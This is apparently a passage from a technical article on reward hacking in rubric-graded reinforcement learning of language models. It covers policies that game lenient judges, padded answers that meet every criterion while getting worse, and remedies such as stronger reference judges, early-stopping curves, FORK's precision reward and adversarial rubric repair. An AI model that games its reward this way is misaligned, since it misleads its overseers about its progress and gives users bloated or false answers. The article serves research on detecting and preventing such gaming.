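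The newly credited items weigh 5 + 2 + 3 = 10, and the one credited incorrectly weighs 5, so the exploitation rate is 50%. Meanwhile, the training score rose from 8/18 (0.44) to 18/18 (1.00). If the reference judges also rejected the fluids item at step 200, the reference score rose only from 5/18 (0.28) to 7/18 (0.39). The mistake about fluids doesn't affect the exploitation rate because the judge was already making it.

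With the weak judge, the exploitation rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. The stronger judge greatly reduced exploitation but did not eliminate it, since roughly one in five new credits was still one that no reference judge would have given.

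Before training, GPT-4o-mini gave two to four times as much false credit as GPT-OSS-120B, and over the training runs it gave about seven times as many false credits. Testing judges on the untrained policy's answers can therefore understate how much the choice of judge will matter, because training steers the policy towards answers that the judge wrongly credits. Both judges made the same few kinds of mistake, such as giving credit when an answer met only half of a two-part requirement, and made them in similar proportions.

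A rate of 65% describes only the credits gained in one 25-step window and ignores credits lost in the same window, so it doesn't mean that 65% of everything the policy learned was fake. Some new credits also come from chance, because the policy writes a fresh answer at each checkpoint and may include a point one time and omit it the next. The rate can also rise because valid gains are running out, even if the policy provokes no more grading mistakes than before. A developer should read it next to the reference score, which shows whether anything is still improving.

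### The same pattern on HealthBench

The reference judges used the same kind of machine-written rubric as the training, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested the medical policies on 1,000 HealthBench conversations, using criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1, which was neither a training judge nor a member of the panel, graded the responses. The table shows these results beside the reference scores for the weak-judge run.

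| Step | Weak judge: reference score | Weak judge: HealthBench | Strong judge: HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.246 | 0.214 | 0.214 |
| 100 | 0.332 | 0.255 | 0.266 |
| 200 | 0.365 | 0.293 | 0.303 |
| 250 | 0.379 | 0.291 | 0.307 |
| 300 | 0.369 | 0.282 | 0.317 |
| 350 | 0.379 | 0.285 | 0.319 |
| 450 | 0.360 | 0.277 | 0.316 |

The weak-judge policy peaked at step 200 and then declined. The paper reports that it lost 25% of its gain since the start, but the scores listed there give 19%. The strong-judge policy improved until about step 350 and then stayed level.

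At step 50, the two policies scored 0.2445 and 0.2447, so the weak judge had done no measurable harm by then. Stopping the run trained with the weak judge at step 200 would have kept about three-quarters of the best gain achieved with the strong judge, so early stopping limits the damage from a weak judge but doesn't make up for using one.

HealthBench is itself graded with rubrics, so agreement between it and the panel can't rule out faults that rubrics tend to miss. When judges compared answers without a rubric, they mostly preferred the untrained model, even over the policy trained with the strong judge.

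### How far the result can be trusted

A 7-billion-parameter policy might game its judge because it has little else to learn. To test this, Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the medical run against GPT-4o-mini with 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The larger policies reached higher reference scores, but their exploitation rates also began near 39% and climbed by about 25 points. All three policies belong to one model family, so the test covers differences in size but not other kinds of model.

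A bigger gap is that the team trained only once per setting, for lack of compute, so their error bars cover the choice of test prompts but not variation between training runs. *Rubric-Guided Self-Distillation* (Rezaei, Mahmoud and colleagues, 2026), from the same laboratory, reports that three runs of a similar medical set-up differed by only about 0.4 points at their peak, less than the 1.5 points that the weak-judge policy lost on HealthBench. This comparison is only a rough guide, because the paper mainly concerns a training method with no judge in the loop, and runs with reward gaming may vary more than runs without it.

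Independent studies have found the same pattern, so it is less likely to be a fluke. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) trained a newer model, Qwen3-8B, on HealthBench and had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro grade its answers to held-out prompts. The training reward rose while the panel's scores fell, whether the training judge was GPT-4o-mini or the much more recent GPT-5.4-mini, so replacing an old cheap judge with a newer cheap one may not be enough to prevent gaming. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) also saw reference scores peak and then decline while GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising.

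No person graded answers during any of Mahmoud and colleagues' runs. They call their exploitation rates a conservative lower bound because they count a credit as incorrect only when all three reference judges reject it. That would hold if unanimous rejections were always right, but the earlier test against human experts showed that the panel makes mistakes. The contrast between the judges is too large for these mistakes to explain, but the exact percentages could be too high or too low.

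### The self-internalization gap

Reference judges are expensive, and sometimes a developer has none that is clearly better than the training judge. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check called the self-internalization gap, which needs only the policy and the rubrics. It measures how closely the answers the policy writes without seeing the rubric match those it would write if it could see it.

At each checkpoint, the check uses the log-probability of a text, which is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to each token (a word or part of a word), averaged over the text. It is always zero or negative, and a value closer to zero means the model was more likely to write that text.

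1. Put the rubric for a test prompt into the policy's instructions and sample ten answers. The instructions tell the policy to follow the criteria without mentioning them, and to remain truthful if a criterion would require a falsehood.
2. Compute the average log-probability of each answer with the rubric still in the instructions.
3. Compute it again for exactly the same answer, with only the user's question in front of the policy.
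4. Subtract the figure with the rubric from the figure without it, and average the differences over all ten answers to each of the 300 prompts.

Suppose a reply to the parent has an average log-probability per token of −0.6 with the rubric and −0.9 without it. The gap is −0.3, so each token is on average about 74% as likely without the rubric as with it. If the gap later shrinks to −0.1, that figure rises to 90%, and the policy has become much more inclined to write that sort of reply without the rubric. The size of the gap estimates the per-token Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

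The gap can show when to stop training because the answers written with the rubric in view are a good target. The reference judges scored them between 0.75 and 0.83 in medicine and between 0.65 and 0.69 in science throughout the weak-judge runs, far above anything the policy achieved without seeing the rubric. As long as training teaches the policy to meet the rubrics' criteria, its ordinary behaviour moves towards these answers and the gap closes. Once training mostly teaches it which wordings GPT-4o-mini will accept, there is no reason for its behaviour to keep moving towards the answers written with the rubric.

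In all four runs, the gap followed the reference score closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97 during training. These correlations are weaker evidence than they seem, because any two quantities that both improve steadily for half a run will correlate strongly. The timing of the peaks is better evidence. With the weak judge, the gap stopped closing in mid-training, and in every run it was narrowest within 100 steps of the best reference score. The training score always peaked at or next to the final checkpoint, so it was no help in deciding when to stop.

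Among the policies trained on medicine with the weak judge, the gap was narrowest at the step with the best reference score for the 7-billion and 14-billion-parameter models (steps 250 and 200), and 75 steps before it for the largest. Choosing the checkpoint by the gap would have lowered the reference score by at most 0.13% from its best, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for choosing it by the training score. Training for too long therefore did only modest harm by this measure, but the harm was larger on HealthBench, and the extra steps also used compute.

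Mahmoud and colleagues also checked whether the gap simply reflects longer answers, which tend to contain more predictable scaffolding. Medical answers grew 4.1 times as long with the weak judge and 2.8 times as long with the strong one. If length were closing the gap, it should have closed more with the weak judge, but it closed less.

The gap can't detect a bad rubric. It measures the policy against the policy's own attempt to satisfy the rubric, so a policy that learns to pad its answers because the rubric rewards padding will appear to improve. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing to the end of training, even though rubric-free judges mostly preferred the untrained model. The gap would also stop being an independent check if a developer used it as a training objective. Rezaei and colleagues do something close to that by training a policy to match a frozen copy of itself that can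 see the rubric, so they need a separate measure of success.

### A policy graded by a copy of itself

All of this assumes that evaluators who disagree with the training judge are more reliable than it is. Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) provide the best available test of this assumption in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, because they brought in human experts at the end.

Goel and colleagues, mostly at Meta, trained Qwen3-30B-A3B to write research plans. A language model read published papers and extracted from each a research goal and a ten-item rubric for judging plans to reach it. The training judge was a frozen copy of the policy from before training, and it could see the rubric and a reference solution. This judge might be too lenient, since a model of the same name was the most lenient judge in Mahmoud and colleagues' comparison. Goel and colleagues also found that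 models small enough to run locally grade too leniently, so they told the judge to list a plan's weaknesses before giving any verdicts. An item counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan broke none of seven general guidelines, such as being specific and not wasting money or effort.

They also had Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, grade plans for held-out goals during training. The score the policy gave its own plans kept rising. Claude's score rose with it until about step 120, then began to diverge, and the later plans contained more superfluous detail. The team kept the policy from step 100.

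The curves for individual guidelines were more revealing than the overall score. The judge graded the plans as steadily more efficient in cost and effort, while Claude graded them as less efficient. A developer who looked only at the overall score up to step 100 would have seen the two judges mostly agreeing and missed the growing problem.

The team then asked 25 machine-learning experts to compare plans by the original and the trained model for 100 research goals, with three experts per goal and 45 minutes for each comparison. The experts preferred the trained model's plan 70% of the time. When all three agreed, they chose the trained model's plan for 31 goals and the original's for 2. But they judged the trained model's plan more feasible only 36.4% of the time and clearer to carry out only 43.7% of the time. The comparison confirmed both the gains and the fault that Claude had detected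 but the policy's own copy had missed.

A jury of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 also found improvements for medical papers and for recent preprints in other sciences. The paper reports relative gains of 12–22% in its abstract but 10–15% in its results. No human experts judged those fields, and Claude was not fully independent because it had helped select the training examples and had decided when each run should stop.

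The jury's verdicts were also unreliable on individual plans. Their agreement with the experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.297, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Such a jury can show whether the average score over hundreds of prompts is rising or falling, but its verdict on a single answer is too unreliable to determine whether the policy gamed the reward. The experts also didn't see any plans from after step 120, so there is no human confirmation that the late gains were false.

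### A monitoring checklist

A developer can follow a rubric-trained policy with five curves.

| Curve | Who grades | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Training score | The training judge | Every step, at no extra cost |
| Training judge's score on fixed held-out prompts | The training judge | Every 20–25 steps |
| Reference score on the same held-out answers | A stronger judge from another model family | Every 20–25 steps |
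| Exploitation rate | Both judges' verdicts, compared by criterion | Every 20–25 steps |
| Score on an outside benchmark | A model that is neither the training judge nor the reference judge | Every 50 steps |

The self-internalization gap is worth plotting on the same chart if the developer has enough compute to measure it, and it is essential when no stronger judge is available. Plotting scores for separate qualities, as Goel and colleagues did, requires no extra grading if the judge already reports them.

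Reference grading is affordable because it happens rarely. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, the training judge graded about a million answers. Three reference judges grading 300 answers at each of 20 checkpoints would need 18,000 calls, assuming one call per rubric. Yang and colleagues paid about twenty times as much per token for their reference judge as for GPT-4o-mini. At that ratio, three reference judges would add roughly a third to the grading bill, and one would add about an eighth.

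Checks need to continue throughout the run. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* added known biases to a judge and found that gaming began as early as step 68 with one bias and as late as step 478 with another. It counts gaming as starting when the gap between the biased and clean scores is wide and the shortcut is also common among high-scoring answers. It therefore makes sense to read a sample of the top-scoring answers at each checkpoint as well as the score curves. The paper also tests an automated agent that reads training logs to detect gaming.

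| What the curves do | What it probably means | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Training and reference scores rise together | The policy is getting better at what the rubric measures | Continue |
| The training score stays above the reference score by a steady margin | The training judge is lenient but the policy isn't exploiting it further | Continue |
| The training score rises and the reference score is flat over several checkpoints | Most new credit is mistaken | Pause and read the newly credited answers |
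| The training score rises and the reference score falls | The policy is gaming the judge | Stop, and return to the checkpoint with the best reference score |
| Both rise, but judges without the rubric prefer older answers | The rubric leaves something out | Stop and revise the rubric |

Yang and colleagues explain that the direction of the curves matters more than the distance between them, because a judge's constant bias shifts its whole curve up or down but can't make the reference score fall while the training score rises. They concede that a reference judge could still mislead if its errors change as the policy changes, for instance if it gives lower scores to a style the policy is gradually adopting.

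Small changes in score may be noise. *Designing Reward Signals for Portable Query Generation* (2026), a study of training for job search, used its more expensive judge to grade 1,000 of about 50,000 test cases and treated scores within about 0.03 of each other as tied. By that standard, the weak-judge policy's entire decline on HealthBench would count as a tie. Using the same prompts at every checkpoint helps because the developer can then measure the change on each prompt, which is usually much less noisy than comparing two averages.

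*EvalStop* (2026), a tool for managing training jobs on shared hardware, ends a job after a set number of consecutive declines in the evaluation score and keeps the best checkpoint. On the weak-judge HealthBench curve, measured every 50 steps, a limit of two declines would have ended the run at step 300 and kept the policy from step 200. A limit of three would never have ended it, because a rise of 0.003 at step 350 would have reset the count. A more forgiving rule stops the run when three or four checkpoints in a row have failed to beat the best score so far. That would have ended this run at step 350 or 400 and kept the step-200 policy.

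Whichever rule the developer uses, the reference judge's score at the chosen checkpoint will be slightly too high, because the developer picked that checkpoint for its high score. The final comparison with the untrained model should therefore use prompts that were not used to choose the checkpoint. Goel and colleagues point out that no stronger judge exists for a frontier model, so people will have to do the checking during training as well as at the end.

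## Padded answers that meet the criteria and get worse

Using a better judge during training and stopping training at the right time both limit the credit an answer gets by mistake, but neither helps when an answer earns every point fairly and is still worse than a shorter one.

Suppose a model has extended the doctor's rubric for the feverish child. The original four items keep their weights of 5 for dehydration, 3 for fluids, 2 for dosage and 5 for avoiding aspirin. The model adds items for explaining what a fever is (2), listing at least three possible causes (2), reminding the parent that the reply can't replace a doctor's advice (2) and organising the reply under headings (1). The weights now total 22. A short reply that covers only the original four items scores 15/22, or 0.68. The table shows what the policy gains or loses by changing that reply.

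| Change to the short reply | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Add a paragraph on what a fever is | +0.09 |
| Add a list of possible causes | +0.09 |
| Add a reminder to consult a doctor | +0.09 |
| Add headings | +0.05 |
| Repeat the advice on fluids under two of the headings | 0 |
| Claim that antibiotics will bring the fever down by morning | 0 |
| Move the signs of dehydration to the last paragraph | 0 |

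With all seven changes the reply scores 1.00, and the judge has made no mistakes. But the parent now has to read to the end to find the advice that matters tonight, and is told something false about antibiotics. GRPO then trains the model to favor the padded reply over the short one.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on a weighted sum of medical criteria. Given only "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters, or roughly 1,800 words. The reply failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the advice to see a doctor not be buried in verbose text.

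The team also edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Rewording an answer changed the reward by about one point, which gives an idea of the noise. Naming a checklist item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.9. So the reward already favoured padding before any training.

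### Judges with and without the rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues measured the decline in quality in their medical run that used the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Their three reference judges compared the final policy's answers to 500 prompts with the untrained model's answers, once with the rubric and once without it. In the rubric-free comparison, the judges saw only the question and the two answers, rated each answer from 1 to 7 on five qualities, and then gave it an overall rating. The judges saw every pair in both orders, to cancel out any preference for the answer that came first.

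Judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they didn't. The same three models judged both comparisons, so a difference in the judges' ability can't explain the reversal. Both comparisons produced a clear winner by majority vote on 432 prompts. On 304 of those, the judges favoured the trained answer with the rubric and the untrained answer without it.

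| Rubric-free rating (1 to 7) | Untrained | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

All three judges agreed on whether completeness, correctness, conciseness and relevance each improved or declined. The effect was smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the rubric-free judges preferred the untrained model on 407 (57%) of the 718 prompts with a clear winner.

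A better training judge reduced the loss in quality but didn't prevent it. Policies trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge lost 2.26 points of overall quality in medicine and 1.65 in science, while those trained with GPT-OSS-120B lost 0.95 and 0.31. Even in the best of the four runs, science with GPT-OSS-120B, the policy won only 37.6% of rubric-free comparisons with the model it started from.

### Presence and absence criteria

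Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the make-up of the rubrics is the cause. A presence criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a list of symptoms, while an absence criterion rewards it for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented eligibility rule. The team had a language model sort all 12,956 criteria for the 500 prompts, and found that presence criteria carry 90.2% of the rubric weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest fitting neither class. On HealthBench, where physicians wrote many penalties, the shares are 76.1% and 22.5%.

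| What the criterion asks for | Share of weight | Satisfied before training | Satisfied after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| A specific statement | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| A list of items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style or format | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| A safety disclaimer | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mention of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| All presence criteria | 90.2% | 27.6% | 42.5% |
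| Respect for a constraint | 5.0% | 59.4% | 53.0% |
| Freedom from errors | 3.6% | 36.2% | 39.1% |
| All absence criteria | 8.6% | 51.6% | 49.6% |

A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in an answer, but not every way the answer might mislead, ramble or overstate. The lopsided weights are therefore roughly what one would expect when someone writes a rubric item by item. The policy improved on the criteria that carried the most weight, but such gains can mean little. For example, the share of disclaimer criteria that answers satisfied more than doubled, yet the rubric-free judges rated the answers slightly less safe than before.

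Over the run, the average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Mahmoud and colleagues followed each prompt across eight checkpoints and subtracted the prompt's average from each measurement. Hard prompts, which attract both low rubric scores and many errors, would otherwise have hidden the pattern. When an answer satisfied more presence criteria than usual for its prompt, it tended to be longer (a correlation of 0.53), to make more factual claims (0.44) and to make more false ones (0.20). Absence criteria showed no relation to length or to the number of claims.

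However, the share of false claims was essentially uncorrelated with the presence score (−0.01). The extra claims were about as reliable as the others, but adding them increased the number of errors. If one claim in ten is wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains two errors and one with 50 contains five.

These are correlations, and many things change together over a training run. The team acknowledges that it can't say whether the rubrics' balance caused the padding, because it never trained a policy on rubrics with a different balance. It describes the milder results on HealthBench as consistent with that benchmark's more balanced criteria. But those criteria can't explain the rubric-free ratings, because the policy didn't train on them and the rubric-free judges didn't see them. A more likely reason is that the policy padded less on HealthBench prompts, where its answers reached only 3,444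 characters.

### Do rubric-free judges simply prefer short answers?

The instructions for the rubric-free judges support this suspicion. The judges score conciseness separately, and they are instructed to score a response that lists many items but gets several wrong below a shorter, fully accurate one. The scale for factual correctness also counts errors, with one or two false claims earning a 5 and five or more a 1. The answer with 50 claims in the example above would drop from 5 to 1 even with the same share of false claims. Part of the fall in factual correctness may therefore come from added length rather than lower accuracy per claim. The parent of a sick child is still worse off with five false statements than with two, unless the extra true ones are useful.

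But the judges don't reject answers just for being long. In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 the same instructions and had it compare the untrained model's answers with those of a policy trained on a different reward, FORK, described below. The FORK policy's answers averaged 3,533 characters, 45% more than the untrained model's 2,432, and GPT-5.4 preferred them on 68.0% of prompts. Longer answers can evidently win if the extra text is useful.

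Grading with physicians' criteria led to the same conclusion as judging without a rubric. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the policy's score rose from 26.6 to 32.1 on criteria similar to those used in training. It fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on held-out criteria that physicians had agreed on, which test whether the reply gets the decision right for the particular user. Halving the limit on response length made answers 42% shorter and left the held-out score at 27.1. This is a limited test of whether length caused the drop, because unrestricted answers were about four times as long as the untrained model's, so the shortened ones were probably still more than twice as long. A language model did the grading, although it applied criteria that physicians had written.

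The win rates depend heavily on the judge's instructions. Ryu and colleagues repeated some comparisons with instructions that Rezaei and colleagues had written for earlier work. One experimental policy, whose answers averaged 6,748 characters, beat the untrained model on 20.7% of prompts under Mahmoud and colleagues' instructions and on 88.6% under Rezaei and colleagues' instructions. Ryu and colleagues did not retest policies trained on the ordinary rubric score because these had done so badly the first time, so this work doesn't show whether they would still lose.

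The results also depend on the judge. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* had two models compare answers without a rubric. In medicine, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model in 65.7% of pairs and GPT-5.6-luna in 93.6%. In science, the figures were 1.2% and 90.3%, respectively. Both judges overwhelmingly preferred the trained policy in creative and practical writing. The evidence that padding harms medical answers is fairly solid, but a figure such as 78.4% applies only to one set of judges and instructions.

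### Changing the weights, the criteria or the sum

Giving absence criteria more weight barely reduced padding, which suggests that underweighting them was not the main cause. Ryu and colleagues let a model raise the weight of each absence criterion, several times over if necessary. The answers averaged 9,106 characters, compared with 9,195 under the ordinary rubric score, and did about as poorly with the rubric-free judge.

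In the fever example, raising the aspirin item's weight from 5 to 50 doesn't penalize the false claim about antibiotics or the buried advice, because both replies avoid aspirin. Changing weights affects only the faults that some criterion covers, so missing criteria probably contribute more to the problem than low weights.

Another remedy is to add generic criteria to every rubric. Ryu and colleagues added two, which required every part of the answer to be necessary and every claim to be correct, but answers shrank only to 8,457 characters. Each criterion is graded yes or no on the whole answer, and an answer that long almost always contains something unnecessary, so the criteria rarely distinguish between sampled answers.

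*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes the problem to the weighted sum, in which easy items can make up for a missed decision, as in the bicarbonate example. The researchers kept the criteria unchanged but sorted them into a few groups, and gave credit for a group only if the answer met every criterion in it. This raised the physicians' score from 26.0 to 34.9. Implicit aggregation, which gives one rating for the whole list, raised it to 36.7.

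ProRubric, the full version of the method, also attaches to each group of criteria a failure that cancels the group's credit, such as delaying urgent care. It scored 36.8, even though its answers still ran to 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. This is better evidence than the shortened answers provided that length alone isn't the problem. But ProRubric recovered less than two-fifths of the score lost under the weighted sum. The reward still adds up credit across groups, so a policy gains by writing more until it has satisfied every group. In science, grouping the unchanged criteria raised scores by at most 3.2 points.

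### Charging for length

The simplest way to discourage padding is to charge for each character. HealthBench Professional, a newer OpenAI benchmark built on clinicians' conversations, does this when it grades finished models. As the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) sets out, the adjusted score is

adjusted score = rubric score − c × (length − 2,000)

where length is in characters and c is 0.0000294. An answer of 2,000 characters keeps its score, and the 10,900-character reply about the baby would lose 0.26. On a harder subset of the original HealthBench, c is 0.0000784. KMed-31B, a medical model whose answers there average about 4,100 characters, loses around 16 points out of 100.

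In training, a length penalty of this kind would discourage only padding that earns no rubric credit. Suppose a rubric has 30 equally weighted items, and the policy can satisfy one of them by adding a 150-character sentence. The sentence adds 0.033 to the reward and the penalty subtracts 0.004, or 0.012 at the higher rate, so the policy gains by including it whether or not the reader needs it.

A heavier length penalty would also cut useful text, because it lowers the score as much for a warning as for a pleasantry of the same length. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system, reports rubric scores by length for 525 of the system's answers. Answers under 2,000 characters, which left out required content, had the lowest average score, 0.47, while those between 4,000 and 5,000 characters averaged 0.71.

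A length penalty can keep responses from growing longer and longer during training. In *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026), researchers trained a model to reason about sound. When they removed the length penalty from the reward, responses kept growing without a matching gain in correctness.

### How FORK works

FORK penalizes unnecessary or incorrect sentences rather than length. Ryu and colleagues start from two measures used to judge search engines. Recall is the share of the relevant documents that a search finds, and precision is the share of the returned documents that are relevant. A search can reach perfect recall by returning every document, and a padded answer does roughly the same. A rubric score measures recall, since it is the share of the wanted content that the answer contains. FORK adds a measure of precision, the share of the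 answer's sentences that are both necessary and correct.

For each sampled answer, the training judge goes through these steps:

1. It splits the answer into units of about one sentence, leaving out greetings, headings and transitions.
2. It decides which criteria the answer meets. Their weighted share is the recall, exactly as in an ordinary rubric score.
3. For each criterion met, it lists the sentences that meet it. The criterion has one point of credit, which those sentences share equally.
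4. It looks at the credit each sentence has collected and sets a threshold for this answer. Sentences at or above the threshold count as necessary, except those that only repeat an earlier necessary sentence.
5. It decides separately whether each sentence is factually correct. One error makes the whole sentence incorrect.
6. It divides the number of sentences that are both necessary and correct by the total number of sentences. The result is the precision.

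In the reply to the parent, if only one sentence advised offering small sips often, it would get a full point. If three sentences gave that advice, each would get a third of a point. A sentence that was the only one to meet two criteria would get two points, and the paragraph about antibiotics would get none.

The threshold varies with the question. If a user asks for a list of steps, many sentences may properly share the credit for one criterion, and a high threshold would remove them all.

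The reward combines precision (P) and recall (R) in a weighted harmonic mean:

reward = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

When β is 1, precision and recall count equally, and a larger β gives more weight to recall. Suppose a long reply to the parent covers 90% of the rubric weight, but only 8 of its 40 sentences are necessary and correct. Its recall is 0.9 and its precision is 0.2. A shorter reply covers 80% of the weight, and 7 of its 10 sentences are necessary and correct, so its recall is 0.8 and its precision is 0.7. The long reply gets the higher ordinary rubric score, 0.9 to 0.8. With β at 1, the long reply's FORK score is 2 × 0.2 × 0.9 / 1.1, or 0.33, and the short reply's is 2 × 0.7 × 0.8 / 1.5, or 0.75.

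A plain average would also favour the short reply, by 0.75 to 0.55, but the harmonic mean penalises imbalance more. Very low precision keeps the reward low however high the recall is, so the policy can't use one to make up for the other. When Ryu and colleagues trained with a plain average, the policy traded recall for precision, scoring 6.3 points lower on recall and 2.1 points higher on precision than with the harmonic mean.

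### What FORK achieved

Ryu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the medical part of RubricHub with each reward, using Qwen3.6-35B-A3B as the training judge. GPT-5.4 then graded the results. The win rate is the share of prompts on which GPT-5.4, without seeing a rubric, preferred the trained model's answer to the untrained model's.

| Reward | Recall | Precision | Length (characters) | Win rate, RubricHub-Medical | Win rate, HealthBench |
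|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 22.6 | 46.6 | 2,432 | – | – |
| Ordinary rubric score | 35.7 | 25.5 | 9,195 | 3.1% | 7.1% |
| Two generic criteria added | 37.6 | 27.6 | 8,457 | 4.3% | 18.5% |
| Absence criteria reweighted | 36.4 | 24.2 | 9,106 | 8.5% | 6.3% |
| Criteria added during training (OnlineRubrics) | 38.7 | 26.8 | 8,736 | 10.6% | 22.1% |
| Overall preference over the untrained answer | 27.5 | 47.5 | 3,584 | 65.4% | 71.6% |
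| Precision with generic criteria | 33.8 | 47.7 | 4,312 | 44.0% | 63.4% |
| FORK, β = 1 | 32.5 | 53.2 | 3,533 | 68.0% | 74.1% |

The abstract compares FORK with "the original recall-based reward" and gives win rates of 68.0% against 10.6% on the RubricHub prompts, and 74.1% against 22.1% on HealthBench. The lower figures are actually for OnlineRubrics, the best of the coverage-based rewards. The ordinary rubric score had win rates of only 3.1% and 7.1%, so the abstract understates FORK's gain over it.

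The paper's claim of similar coverage does not fit the policy with those win rates, whose recall on RubricHub-Medical is 3.2 points below that of the ordinary reward. It fits a second policy, trained with β at 1.25, which has a recall of 35.8 and still writes answers less than half as long as the ordinary reward's. In science, that setting won 61.5% of comparisons on RubricHub and 67.1% on ResearchQA, a set of research questions, although its recall on ResearchQA fell from 64.4 to 58.9. Raising β to 2 lowered both precision and recall, so β needs tuning.

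In one published example, a user asked the policy trained with the ordinary reward whether allergies cause coughing and whether there is a medicine for it. The policy answered, signed off as "Qwen", and started again with an additional note. It signed off twice more, recommended the same three antihistamines four times, and stopped in the middle of a list. In a science example, the policy worked out a correct answer, then added a verification step that contradicted it.

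Some of the policy's 3.1% may be due to answers that stop mid-sentence. Ryu and colleagues used a limit of 2,000 tokens, and the average answer was probably near it, since its 9,195 characters are roughly 2,000 tokens of English. A judge has good reason to mark down an answer that breaks off, but a user with a higher limit would see a different fault.

FORK improves on the untrained model mostly in coverage. The rubric-free judge rated its answers higher for completeness (5.73 against 4.83) and safety (6.06 against 5.46), but lower for conciseness (4.49 against 5.58). Factual correctness was about level (4.81 against 4.90), so there's no sign that FORK made the model more accurate. It taught the policy to say more of what the reader needs and avoided most of the harm that the ordinary reward does.

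FORK's advantage over the generic criteria is smaller than it appears in the table. Asking about necessity and correctness once per answer barely helped, but asking about them for each sentence cut length by more than half and raised the win rate from 3.1% to 44.0%. FORK's credits added another 24 points. Under the instructions from Rezaei and colleagues, judging each sentence still helped, but the credits added little. The policy trained with generic precision criteria won 84.6% on RubricHub-Medical and 87.3% on HealthBench, and FORK won 84.8% and 88.6%.

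### Deciding which sentences are necessary

Necessity is hard for judge models to assess. Ryu and colleagues compared five candidate training judges with the majority view of GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 on 40 answers. The judge they chose had a correlation of 0.70 with that majority on factual correctness and 0.72 on whether an answer met a criterion, but only 0.53 on whether a sentence was necessary. No candidate exceeded 0.58 on necessity. They therefore infer necessity from the rubric instead of having the judge rate it directly.

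To check the inference, they deleted sentences from 40 answers and measured the rubric score as they went. When they started with the sentences FORK had marked unnecessary, the score hardly moved until 40% of the sentences were gone. When they started with the sentences a judge had called unnecessary when asked directly, the score fell steadily from the beginning.

The test favours FORK by design. FORK marks a sentence as unnecessary when it contributes little to any criterion, so deleting such sentences could hardly lower a score based on those criteria. The test shows that FORK can match sentences to criteria, but not whether a reader would miss the deleted sentences.

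Readers sometimes value content that the rubric doesn't cover. Suppose the parent's rubric has no item on how long a fever can last before the child should see a doctor, and the shorter reply adds one accurate sentence about it. An ordinary rubric score would not change. FORK would count the sentence as unnecessary, lowering precision from 7/10 to 7/11 and the reward from 0.75 to 0.71. FORK therefore depends more on a complete rubric than the reward it replaces does, because it discourages useful content that the rubric's author forgot. A developer who doubts the rubrics might do better to have a judge assess each sentence directly, even though the judgments would be noisier.

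## Repairing rubrics before and during training

FORK and the other changes to the reward formula keep the same list of criteria, but a developer can also repair the list. Before training, they can find bad answers that pass the rubric and add criteria for what it missed. During training, they can change which criteria count as the policy's behavior changes.

### Attacking the rubric before training

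A developer can test a rubric with little effort by writing the worst answer that still passes every item. For the four-item rubric on the feverish child, that answer might be: "Offer small sips often. If there are few wet nappies, get medical help. The dose of a fever medicine depends on the child's weight. Any antibiotics left over from last winter will bring the fever down by morning." This reply scores 1.00, although its claim about antibiotics is false and risky.

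The developer then adds an item that the reply fails. "The reply does not recommend leftover antibiotics" blocks only one false claim, while "The reply recommends no treatment that is useless against a fever" blocks more but requires the judge to know some medicine. After that, the developer attacks the rubric again, perhaps with a reply that doesn't mention the signs of dehydration until the end of the third page.

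Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, hand this work to language models. Their system, RubricArmor, repeats these steps for each prompt:

1. An attacker model reads the question, the rubric and a record of earlier attempts. It writes a complete answer meant to pass every criterion while failing the task, and it names the defect.
2. The judge grades the answer. The attack continues only if the answer gets full marks.
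3. A separate quality judge sees the question, the answer and the alleged defect, but not the rubric or the score. It decides whether the defect is real and does substantial harm.
4. A repair model makes the smallest change to the rubric that would catch the defect.
5. The judge grades the answer again, and the answer must now fail at least one item. A reviewer model checks that the other valid criteria have survived.

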